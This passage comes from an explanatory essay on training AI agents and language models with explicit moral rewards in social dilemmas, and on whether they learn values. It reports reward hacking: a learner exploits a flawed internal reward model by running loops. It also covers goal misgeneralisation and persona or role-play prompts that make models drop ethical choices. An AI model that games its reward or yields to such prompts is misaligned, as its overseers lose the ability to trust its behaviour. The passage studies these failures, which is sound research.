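Tennant and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned a bias towards cooperation because it was always best in training, or that they may have been unable to take the opponent's last move into account. The second explanation can't explain this failure, since a random player's last move doesn't help to predict its next one. A model that used only the payoffs would have defected.

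The first explanation fits the training better. The payoff table in the prompt was the same for all 1,000 episodes, and cooperating always produced the higher total. A model that added up the payoffs would have earned the same reward as one that simply preferred action1, so the training did not favour adding up the payoffs.

### What the models learned about the names

In the main transfer tests, the researchers renamed the actions action3 and action4 to check that the models hadn't just memorised the original names. The results were similar. But cooperating still had the lower number, so a model that had learned to choose the lower number could also pass this test.

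Another test kept the original action names but swapped their meanings, so that action1 now meant defecting. The selfish models then appeared very moral because they kept choosing action2, and the models with moral training appeared less moral. The models had learned to choose actions by name, and the new payoff table did not change this.

The layout of the table also mattered. Reversing only the rows or only the columns made little difference. When the researchers reversed both, the selfish models chose cooperation about as often as they had previously chosen defection, apparently because cooperation was now where defection had been in the table.

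The behaviour carried over best when the prompt still contained payoffs, and models responded similarly when the same numbers were given in ordinary sentences. Their choices were closer to random in a story about cleaning a shared flat, or when the prompt named the Prisoner's Dilemma but left out the numbers, although the selfish models still leaned towards defecting and the models with moral training towards cooperating.

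In prompts that mentioned only a game and two action names, the deontological models usually chose action3. Tennant and colleagues acknowledge that this could be a general tendency to cooperate or a habit of choosing the lower number.

The models were prompted to get the highest possible score even when the reward was moral. In a single round, the correct response is to defect, but the deontological and utilitarian rewards taught the models to respond differently. This could be a strength, since a moral preference is of little use if any request for a high score overrides it. But a user who asks for the most points gets something else, with no reason given, because the models were also instructed not to explain their answers. The models may have learned to put morality before the request, or to ignore the request altogether.

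### Explicit rewards and human feedback

Developers usually teach language models values through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a second model learns to predict people's rankings and supplies the reward. A newer method, direct preference optimisation, trains the language model directly on the rankings.

Tennant and colleagues argue that an explicit reward is more transparent than learning from human rankings, and cheaper because it needs no human raters. Values learned from rankings also depend on who does the ranking, and a model that seems to have good values may only be imitating the morality of the person it is talking to.

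However, human feedback covers far more situations. People can rank two answers about anything, whereas someone has to define a moral reward for each environment, as Tennant and colleagues point out. Their experiment didn't include a model trained on human rankings for the same task, so we can't tell which method works better. They asked untrained models to follow a moral value, but these models rarely gave a permitted answer, so this comparison was uninformative too.

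The claim of transparency also applies more clearly to the reward than to the model that learns from it. Anyone who reads that the reward is "the sum of both payoffs" would expect a utilitarian model to defect in Defective Coordination, but it didn't, and the researchers discovered this only by testing it.

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) accept in their position paper, *A Roadmap for Human-Agent Moral Alignment*, that explicit rewards are simple, inflexible and unable to adapt to different users' preferences. They propose combining these rewards with reward models learned from human preferences. The explicit part would provide a fixed foundation that anyone can inspect, and the learned part would adjust the language model's behaviour to particular users' moral preferences.

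This division of labour is sensible, but the designer must again decide how to weight the two rewards. If the designer simply adds them, a strong enough learned preference can override the supposedly fixed value.

### Imitating calculated choices

A designer who can write down a moral utility function may not need to train an agent by trial and error. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2026, first circulated in 2025), Lu, Dhanda and colleagues calculated the best choices under such a function and trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to imitate them.

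Their moral agent is *homo moralis*, a type from economic theory that gives some weight to what would happen if everyone acted as it does:

$$u(x) = (1-\kappa)\,\pi(x,\hat y) + \kappa\,\pi(x,x)$$

Here π(x, ŷ) is the agent's expected payoff from strategy x, given its beliefs ŷ about the other player, and π(x, x) is its payoff if the other player used the same strategy. The weight κ was 0.5 for the moral agent and 0 for a "rational" agent rewarded only for its own payoff. This is close to the introspection reward of Anastassacos and colleagues, in which an agent simulates playing against a copy of itself.

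With the payoffs 3, 0, 4 and 1, this agent earns 1 less against its real opponent by cooperating than by defecting, but 2 more against its copy (3 instead of 1). It therefore cooperates if 2κ is greater than 1 − κ, that is, if κ is above 1/3.

Lu and colleagues used a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the second player sees the first player's move before choosing. For each agent, they wrote 400 training examples, all with different payoffs. Every example contained a description of the game, a step-by-step calculation and the resulting choices. In 80 per cent of them, the right choices differed from those that other types, such as altruists or people averse to inequality, would make, so that the model couldn't succeed by learning a simpler kind of generosity.

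The table shows how often each type cooperated, averaged over six versions of the game. The human figures come from an earlier laboratory study with 112 people.

| Situation | People | GPT-4o before training | Rational agent | Moral agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving first | 30% | 97% | 100% | 98% |
| Moving second, after cooperation | 31% | 98% | 0% | 89% |
| Moving second, after defection | 6% | 2% | 0% | 6% |

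On average, the moral agent behaved much like the original GPT-4o, which already cooperated far more than people do. However, the moral agent responded more to payoffs. In one version, mutual cooperation paid 45 each, while exploitation paid 90 to one player and 10 to the other. A player equally likely to move first or second would average 50 if everyone cooperated when moving first and defected when moving second. Universal cooperation would bring only 45, so the Kantian part of the formula no longer favours it. In this version, the moral agent's rate of cooperating after the first player cooperated fell to 32 per cent, while the original GPT-4o still cooperated 90 per cent of the time.

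The rational agent mistakenly cooperated every time it moved first, even in that same version, where its own stated beliefs implied that it would earn an average of 27.5 by cooperating and about 50 by defecting. Lu and colleagues suggest that the training examples contained too many games in which cooperating first was the best choice.

They also estimated the utility function parameters that best fit each agent's choices. For the moral agent, κ was 0.41, close to the intended 0.5. But its estimated dislike of having more than the other player was 0.44, while the training examples assumed none. GPT-4o's estimate before training was 0.61, so the training seems to have modified the model's existing generosity rather than replaced it.

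The agents trained only on the Prisoner's Dilemma, but their behaviour also changed in other settings. In a simulated market with two sellers, the moral agent set the lowest prices when the prompt encouraged collusion, and priced below the competitive level when the prompt encouraged competition. These low prices may be good for customers, but they don't obviously follow from the formula. Two sellers who charge the same price earn the most at the monopoly price, so a seller who asks "what if we both did this?" has a reason to charge more. The moral agent may have learned something broader than the formula, or something different from it.

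Supervised training gives the model the right answer to each example, which avoids the noise of trial and error. But the designer must be able to calculate that answer, which may be impossible in Cleanup or a long negotiation. A reward requires only a way to score what the agent has done. The varied payoffs may matter more than the training method, since a model can't get 400 different games right by preferring one action name.

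### Rewarding moral reasoning

Most moral decisions have no payoff table, so in *MoralReason*, An and Du (2026) gave a model written dilemmas, such as whether to help a terminally ill parent die, and rewarded it for choosing and reasoning according to a particular moral theory.

The researchers started with 680 dilemmas, each with two possible actions, on which human annotators had disagreed. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, reasoned through each dilemma as a utilitarian, a deontologist and a virtue ethicist, and its choices were used as the correct answers for the three theories. The researchers kept the 171 dilemmas on which the theories disagreed, and used 119 for training and 50 for testing.

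An and Du used Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with about four billion parameters. After some training in the answer format, they trained a separate copy for each theory by group relative policy optimisation. This method has the model answer the same question several times, here four, and compares each answer's reward with the group's average.

A model earned 3 points for choosing the action that fitted the theory, −1 for choosing the other action and −3 if its choice was unclear. It also earned 0.3 points for each word it used from a list associated with the theory, up to a total of 2. A model that got the full word bonus but chose the wrong action therefore earned 1 point, less than the 3 for a correct choice with none of the listed words. The bonus still rewards using utilitarian vocabulary, whether or not the reasoning led to the choice.

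| Target theory | Score before training | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 0.207 | 0.964 |
| Deontology | 0.207 | 0.657 |
| Virtue ethics | 0.586 | 0.586 |

These scores come from a formula called softmax, which compares the model's agreement with the three theories and converts it into three numbers that add up to 1. They aren't percentages of correct choices. The formula's "temperature" setting can magnify small differences. At a temperature of 0.1, for example, a lead of about 0.4 in raw agreement over each of the other theories would be enough for a score of 0.964.

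An and Du also report the best score each model reached on the test dilemmas during training. The deontological model peaked at step 75 of 150 and then got worse. Choosing the best step by its test score makes a result look better than it would on new dilemmas, and with only 50 dilemmas this could matter.

The paper attributes the lack of progress on virtue ethics to the model's initial preference for it. But a score of 0.586 left plenty of room for improvement, and an existing preference doesn't explain why this model's score fell during training.

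Even so, the utilitarian result is hard to explain as a learned preference for an action name or a position in a table, since the right option varied between dilemmas. The model learned something about which actions count as utilitarian, at least under Claude Sonnet 4's interpretation of the theory. The test dilemmas came from the same collection as the training ones, so the experiment doesn't show how the model would act in a different kind of situation, or when its choices affected another player who could respond.

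### Larger models and reasoning models

The 2025 experiment with Gemma used a model that was very small even for its time. *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (Singh, 2026) repeated the general approach with models of 8, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Some received the game payoff plus a reward for moral actions, while others received the payoff plus a score from 0 to 4 that another language model gave their moral reasoning.

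The largest model, Gemma-2-27B, posed an unexpected difficulty because it already cooperated in over 95 per cent of rounds before training. A reward that responds to defection rarely applies to such a model, and in one run the action reward would have applied to only 10 of 3,040 answers.

Singh therefore tested whether moral training helps a model resist instructions to adopt an immoral persona. The test used 205 written scenarios and scored the model's choices from 0 to 1, with higher scores for less ethical choices. The persona instructions raised the untrained model's score by 0.175 on average, compared with 0.045 after training with the action reward and 0.030 after training with the reasoning reward. Training with random rewards made almost no difference, although one of the two models trained this way had been trained with the same kinds of persona. Role-play as a named fictional character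 remained the most effective way to make the models abandon ethical choices.

The result for the reasoning reward is fairly convincing, because the random rewards had the same range and were given just as often. The result for the action reward is much harder to explain. In a smaller test, a model trained on the game payoffs alone was about as easy to influence as the untrained one, so the action reward would have to account for nearly all the improvement even though it almost never applied. Singh suggests that rare rewards may still steer training in a useful direction, but didn't test whether any rare reward would do the same. Accuracy on a standard set of ethical questions also fell after training, from 78 to 66.5 per cent. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the results were too uncertain to show an improvement.

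Some newer models start out uncooperative. When Lu and colleagues gave their games to o3-mini and o4-mini, two small OpenAI models that reason before answering, cooperation was nearly zero in almost every situation. These models behaved like the selfish agent of economic theory without being trained to.

Exploitation by selfish partners is also a problem for language models. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) trained copies of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct in social dilemmas, some of them on the utilitarian reward, which is the sum of both players' rewards. It also trained agents with a method called Advantage Alignment. These agents cooperated with one another and with the agents trained on summed rewards, but avoided exploitation by selfishly trained ones. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they defected against a player that always defected.

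Researchers have given moral training to models more than ten times the size of the original Gemma, but the clearest effects of a moral reward on play in a social dilemma come from small models. The 27-billion-parameter model was already cooperating, and GPT-4o learned from worked examples instead of a reward. None of these studies gave a moral reward to a model like o3-mini, which starts out selfish and so would have much more room to change.

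## Whether an agent trained this way has learned morality

The utilitarian, deontological and kindness agents from 2023 ended up behaving almost identically, although their rewards were based on three different moral ideas. Someone who only watched them play couldn't tell which value each had learned, or whether they had learned anything that should be called a value.

### Telling the values apart

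An experimenter could separate the three rewards by raising the payoff for exploiting a cooperator in the Prisoner's Dilemma from 4 to 6, so that exploitation gives the highest combined payoff. The table shows what each reward then favours against two fixed opponents.

| Opponent | Utilitarian | Deontological | Kindness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Always defects | Cooperate | Either | Cooperate |

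The utilitarian agent is now easy to identify, because it exploits cooperators. The deontological and kindness agents are harder to tell apart. A well-trained agent that retaliates against a defector can't have the kindness reward, but one that always cooperates could have either, since unconditional cooperation also earns the maximum deontological reward. An experimenter could separate the two by adding a tenth of the agent's game payoff to its reward. Defecting against a constant defector would then earn the agent an extra 0.1. This would make the deontological agent defect, since it is otherwise indifferent, but it is far too little to outweigh the kindness agent's bonus of 5 for cooperating.

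These tests work only if the agents keep learning. The 2023 agents observe the last round's moves but not the payoffs, so a utilitarian agent that had stopped updating its table would keep cooperating in the new game, even where this lowers total welfare. Its reward depended on total welfare, but the policy it learned was just to cooperate.

The table of Q-values preserves some of the difference. With a partner that always cooperates in the original game, the utilitarian agent's values approach 60 for cooperating and 59 for defecting, while the kindness agent's values for the two moves are 5 apart and the deontological agent's are never positive. A designer can therefore use the table to distinguish agents that make the same moves, but someone who sees only the moves has to vary the situation to tell the agents apart. In their manifesto, Tennant and colleagues recommend recording which move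 an agent makes in each state, as well as the outcomes, and measuring behaviour that isn't part of the reward.

The ambiguity is harmless if someone needs only cooperation in one fixed game, but it matters when the payoffs or partners change, because the three values then require different actions.

### A correct reward and the wrong goal

An agent's experience during training can also be consistent with more than one goal, so a designer who knows exactly what the reward is may still be wrong about what the agent has learned from it.

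This differs from reward misspecification, in which the designer writes the wrong formula. If a designer wants both players to do well but chooses the equality reward, two agents that always defect have learned what the formula rewards, but it isn't what the designer wanted.

An agent can learn the wrong goal even when the reward formula is right. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) defines goal misgeneralisation as a failure in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. Suppose a designer gives the utilitarian reward to an agent that can read payoffs, and trains it only on the original Prisoner's Dilemma. Cooperating there always raises the total by 1 and the other player's payoff by 2, so an agent that learned to maximise the total would make the same moves and earn the same reward throughout training as one that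 learned to maximise the other player's payoff. In a new game where cooperating lowers the agent's own payoff by 10 and raises the other player's by 1, the agent maximising the total would defect, while the one maximising the other player's payoff would cooperate and lower the total by 9. It would do so even though it had read the payoffs correctly and nobody had ever rewarded it for self-sacrifice as such.

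*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. It received a positive reward for each correct sphere and a negative one for each mistake, so the reward was accurate. But the agent had learned to follow another player, and it kept following when that player took a wrong route, despite the negative rewards. In social dilemmas, the clearest candidate for goal misgeneralization is the failure of the utilitarian language models to defect when defecting would have raised the total payoff. But a habit of choosing one action name, which is hardly a goal, would explain their choices equally well.

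The problem is less serious for the simplest agents. A four-state table has no unfamiliar states, and if the payoffs change, a learner that still receives the correct moral reward will eventually adjust. Fixed policies in new environments are a greater concern. According to *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024), the failure requires either training that is not diverse enough or a proxy that matches the intended goal in training but diverges from it later. A designer can therefore reduce the risk by training on games in which the likely proxies imply different actions, but only after identifying those proxies. In this example, even a few games in which cooperating lowered the agent's own payoff and achieved almost nothing would have separated the two goals.

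### Acting from duty

Immanuel Kant distinguished between acting in conformity with duty and acting from duty. In his *Groundwork* of 1785, a shopkeeper charges every customer the same fair price because honesty is good for business. The shopkeeper does the right thing, but the action has no moral worth because the motive is profit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy* explains that Hobbes based moral requirements on satisfying one's desires, whereas Kant's supreme principle, the categorical imperative, is not a means to anything else.

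The deontological agent looks a lot like the shopkeeper. It cooperates with cooperators because defecting against them brought a penalty. If the penalty had been a reward, it would have learned to defect against them.

But the agent isn't exactly like the shopkeeper, who wants profit and would presumably cheat if cheating paid better. The agent goes on cooperating after training ends, when its table is fixed and it no longer learns from any reward. The reward explains how the agent came to behave this way, much as an upbringing might explain a person's honesty, but the agent need not be pursuing it. This difference between reward and goal is a danger when a designer wants to predict behaviour, but here it partly answers the charge of self-interest.

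The agent's resemblance to someone acting from duty is only partial, because acting from duty also requires recognising a rule as binding, and a table of eight numbers involves no such recognition. *Moral agents* (Haksar, 1998) presents the Kantian view that moral effort makes sense only from an internal point of view. On this view, there is nothing heroic about a computer solving a mathematical problem, however ingeniously it does so. Kantians hold that an objective account that describes temptation and the overcoming of it purely as dispositions to behave in certain ways leaves out what makes the struggle moral.

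Sanwoolu, of the University of Kansas, accepts that AI may not meet Kant's standard for moral agency but argues that it can still be aligned with Kantian principles. Designers would use the categorical imperative to form the maxims that govern a system's actions and to test whether everyone could follow them.

This is a better goal for engineering, but the deontological agent doesn't really meet it either. Its norm, conditional cooperation, comes from research on how people behave, and neither the agent nor the formula tests whether the norm could be a universal law. Tennant and colleagues associate Kant with an idealised society in which all agents follow norms universally, but they mention it only as an extreme case for future study. It would be more accurate to call the agent "rule-following" than "deontological".

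### A penalty is a price

An agent doesn't need a Kantian motive to obey a prohibition, but its reward must be able to express one. For most useful agents, a designer would have to add the deontological penalty to the game payoff. A large enough gain would then outweigh the penalty, so the penalty would discourage the act without prohibiting it.

An infinite penalty wouldn't solve this. If every available action carries some risk of breaking the rule by accident, they all have an expected value of minus infinity, and the agent has no reason to prefer a 1 per cent risk to a 99 per cent risk. A designer could instead rank policies by violations first and payoffs second, as the ethical embedding of Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues in effect does in a finite environment.

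Some deontologists, known as moderates, hold that a rule against harming someone may give way when obeying it would lead to a catastrophe. A finite penalty is similar in that it can be outweighed. But in the combined reward, the agent's own payoff can outweigh the penalty for betraying a partner, and moderate deontologists don't usually think that a large enough bribe makes betrayal permissible.

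The other solution is to remove forbidden actions from the agent's options, as the manifesto's normative supervisor does. If no action complies fully with the norms, the supervisor passes on a less strictly filtered set of actions so that the agent can still act. Ghasemi and Crowley (2025), in *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, propose a similar "Deontic Guard" that filters out violations before a second component chooses between a virtue-based policy and a utilitarian one.

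A filter can enforce a real prohibition, at least for actions it recognises. But if the filter alone prevents violations, the agent may have learned nothing about the rule, and would then exploit a cooperator as soon as someone switched the filter off. That may be acceptable for safety, but it counts against saying that the agent has learned morality.

### Whether one rewarded action is a virtue

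*On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) describes virtue ethics as "about being rather than doing". A kind person notices what others need, adapts their help to the circumstances, and can tell when help would do harm. The kindness agent would get the same bonus for helping a thief as for helping a neighbour if both actions were labelled "cooperate".

Ghasemi and Crowley describe virtues as habits that persist when incentives, partners or contexts change. They suggest testing for them by swapping an agent's partner or reversing its incentives. The kindness agent would pass both tests, but only because its reward doesn't depend on the partner, the payoffs or anything else a kind person would respond to. Ghasemi and Crowley also cite Aristotle's idea of virtue as a mean between extremes. The agent's reward formula doesn't reflect this idea either, because under it the agent can never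 be too cooperative.

One method they discuss, affinity-based reinforcement learning, tries to give an agent a general tendency instead of a bonus for an act. The designer writes a template policy that makes a virtuous action likely, and training maximises

$$J = \mathbb{E}[R] - \lambda L$$

where R is the agent's return, L is the average squared difference between the agent's action probabilities and the template's, and λ sets how much the difference matters. In a role-playing environment inspired by *Papers, Please*, a video game about a border inspector, a higher λ made the agent choose the honest action more often, across several levels of risk of arrest. At a large λ its behaviour approached the template. This gives the designer a readable way to set a tendency, but the result at high values is close to imitation, and the test involved only one agent in a very simple world.

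Ghasemi and Crowley themselves ask whether methods like this one can avoid reducing all ethical guidance to a single number. If such methods can't, the limitation may apply to reinforcement learning in general, not just to the kindness agent.

Tennant and colleagues write that their agents "implement very simplified forms of ethical systems", and that virtue ethics properly requires a combination of virtues. In the manifesto they add that philosophical theories already simplify human life and have still been useful for centuries. That is a reasonable defence of simple models. But a reward formula, unlike a philosopher's principle, leaves no room for judgement about how to apply it. It settles every case in advance, including those the designer never considered. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) likewise write that one difficulty of teaching machines by reinforcement learning is that reward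 functions can be inadequate to represent complex ethical norms.

### Raising the cost of a good deed

Even if behaviour is the only evidence available, experimenters can look for behaviour that is hard to explain by self-interest. *Doing the right thing for the right reason* (Mao, Reinecke and colleagues, 2023) starts with the example of someone who volunteers at a charity to impress a date. People tend to judge this more harshly than not volunteering at all. An experimenter could test the volunteer's motive by sending the date to work elsewhere or making the shifts longer, and seeing whether the volunteer still turns up.

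Experiments on animals use a similar method. An animal may have to press a lever 2 times for a reward, then 4, 8, 16 and so on. The point at which it gives up, called the break point, measures how strongly it is motivated.

Mao and colleagues propose two criteria for judging that one individual acts more morally than another. The first is that rising costs have less effect on the more moral individual's morally relevant behaviour. The second is that this individual still responds sensibly to costs when nothing moral is at stake. Without the second criterion, an agent that never changes its behaviour would appear highly moral.

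The researchers tested the first criterion in a simulated world with two agents and two kinds of fruit, red and yellow. The tall agent can pick fruit from trees and shrubs and can eat both kinds, but can't tell them apart. The short agent can digest only yellow fruit. It can't reach the trees, doesn't know which plants are trees, and succeeds in only 30 per cent of its attempts to pick from shrubs. The researchers counted it as helping when the short agent tried and failed to take a yellow fruit, the tall agent picked it and put it down, and the short agent then ate it.

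The researchers separated the yellow fruit from the red with a desert, so that the tall agent had to give up reward to help. It could find plenty to eat on the red side, and it earned nothing while crossing. The agent trained with deserts of size 0, 1, 3, 5 and so on up to 15. The tests used even sizes from 0 to 20, so every size except 0 was new to the agent, and the largest were bigger than any it had trained on. Its network weights stayed fixed during the tests, but a memory let it adapt to the conditions it met.

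The short agent was selfish. The tall agent's reward was its own fruit minus a penalty for being ahead, using running totals as Hughes and colleagues had done. Mao and colleagues trained three tall agents that differed in b, the dislike of having more:

| Tall agent | b | Helping as the desert grew |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | Fell, but stayed above B's |
| B | 0.50 | Fell, and stayed below A's |
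| C | 0.25 | Stopped once costs increased |

The order is what we would expect if stronger concern for the other agent makes helping more durable. But Mao and colleagues draw no conclusion about the agents' morality, because they never tested the second criterion. The helpful agents might just have been inflexible, and the researchers think these agents would be unlikely to notice and change their behavior if the short agent were absent. The experiment also had only one agent at each value of b, so chance differences in training could have affected the result.

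The first criterion has a more basic problem. Suppose an agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma receives 3 for mutual cooperation and incurs a penalty of 5 whenever it defects against a cooperator. If the other player always cooperates, the agent will cooperate until the payoff for exploitation exceeds 3 + 5 = 8. With a penalty of 10, it will cooperate until that payoff exceeds 13. The point at which it switches therefore reveals the size of the penalty. But a selfish agent that receives a wage of 5 for each act of cooperation would also switch at 8, so the amount an agent gives up to cooperate can't by itself distinguish a moral motive from a wage.

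The second criterion is a problem for the original moral agents too. An agent with only the deontological or kindness reward never chooses a worse action for a higher payoff, so it fully meets the first criterion. But it ignores its own payoff in every choice, because that payoff isn't part of its reward. It has no reason to prefer a morally neutral action with a payoff of 100 to one with a payoff of 1. To meet both criteria, an agent needs some self-interest and a moral reward that outweighs it.

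Language models allow researchers to vary more of the situation. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) placed language-model agents in a Prisoner's Dilemma and a public goods game, with and without a risk to their survival, and in moral settings such as protecting privacy or keeping production green. All the models cooperated less in the Prisoner's Dilemma than in the public goods game, possibly because the latter allows partial contributions, which count as partly moral. Moral behaviour that depends this much on the type of game is weak evidence of a stable moral motive, though the study didn't directly test Mao and colleagues' two criteria.

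### When the reward stops

Removing the incentive is a more revealing test than making cooperation require a greater sacrifice, since it would expose an agent that cooperates only for the reward. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024), in *Value Internalization*, removed the incentive in a model of child development. A caregiver rewards a learner for good behaviour and then leaves, which tests whether the behaviour continues without the rewards.

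In their first experiment, the learner moves around a five-by-five grid with three obstacles and one green square. It receives a penalty of 0.045 for each step forward. While the caregiver is present, the learner gets a reward of 0.4 for reaching the green square. The caregiver leaves after 6,000 episodes, and the learner keeps learning from whatever reward remains.

An ordinary learner's performance then fell rapidly to zero. Staying put was now the best policy, because moving forward still carried a penalty and no longer brought any benefit.

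Rong and Kleiman-Weiner gave a second learner an internal model of the caregiver's rewards. While the caregiver was present, a neural network learned to predict the social reward for each action in each state. Afterwards, the learner received the network's prediction in place of the missing reward. Its total reward was

$$U = R_e + P\,R_s + (1-P)\,R_i$$

where Rₑ is the reward from the environment, Rₛ the caregiver's reward and Rᵢ the predicted one. P is 1 while the caregiver is present and 0 afterwards. This learner kept reaching the green square as often as one whose caregiver had stayed.

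The internal model also helped when agents that had learned with one obstacle were moved to grids with five. Agents that kept learning from the internal model did significantly better than those with fixed policies, and not significantly worse than those that received the caregiver's true rewards. With ten runs per condition, though, a small disadvantage could have gone undetected.

In a third experiment, a boulder blocked another player's path to the green square, and the learner could help by picking it up and moving it. The caregiver rewarded the learner only when the other player reached the square, and left after 2,400 episodes. A learner with the internal model then kept clearing the path in grids it had not seen before, while one without the model stopped helping.

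When the researchers gave the internal model only a twelfth of the usual data, the learner exploited the model's mistakes. It found loops that the faulty model rewarded, so the internal reward went up while the number of goals reached went down. A learner can also acquire the wrong value because of what is rewarded. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner point out that a caregiver might naturally praise the learner when it moves the boulder, but a simple learner would then treat moving boulders as the goal, not as a way to help someone.

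These results are good evidence that moral behaviour lasts in an agent that keeps learning only if something keeps supplying the reward. A designer could also preserve the behaviour by stopping the learning, but a fixed policy coped less well with new grids. Tennant and colleagues' agents avoid the problem because their moral formula is built in permanently. Whether they have internalised a value depends partly on the definition. Their reward is internal, but so would be the reward from any other formula a designer installed. The internal model is closer to what people mean by "internalised", since the learner acquires it from experience, although it too reflects whatever the caregiver chose to reward.

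### Who chooses the value

The same training method can produce a cooperative agent or a malicious one, as the antisocial agents from 2024 show. The manifesto leaves the choice of value open.

This neutrality is an advantage for research because it lets researchers compare moral theories in simulation using the same method. Tennant and colleagues present such comparisons as a form of computational philosophy, in which researchers use experiments to see what happens in a society whose members hold different principles. A written formula also makes the designer's choice visible, so other people can object to it.

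Making the reward formula visible helps only if the people affected can see it and have some power to change it. Ghasemi and Crowley argue that tests of ethical agents should state their cultural assumptions, because ideas such as justice and public benefit vary between communities. They suggest drawing on more than the usual three Western theories. For instance, the Daoist principle of *wu-wei* could be translated into a reward for reaching a goal through minimal and reversible interventions. This would widen the range of values available, but someone would still have to choose among them and decide how to express a tradition as a numerical reward.

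The owner still has power over the agent after training. The manifesto suggests that ethical reasoning may be more robust if an agent learns it from the start, alongside its other abilities, because others can easily remove a moral component added at the end. In the language-model experiments, changing the reward was enough to make selfish models more cooperative. Tennant and colleagues tested only that direction, but the reverse would probably work too, so a user who dislikes an agent's morals could retrain it.

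People don't choose their first values either. Caregivers reward some behaviour and discourage the rest, and we don't usually conclude from this that children can't become moral. But children can later question what they learned, compare it with other people's views and reject part of it. The agents in these experiments can't, because they have no standard other than their reward by which to judge it. On a Kantian view, they therefore aren't moral agents, though many designers would hesitate to build a machine that could decide to reject its values.
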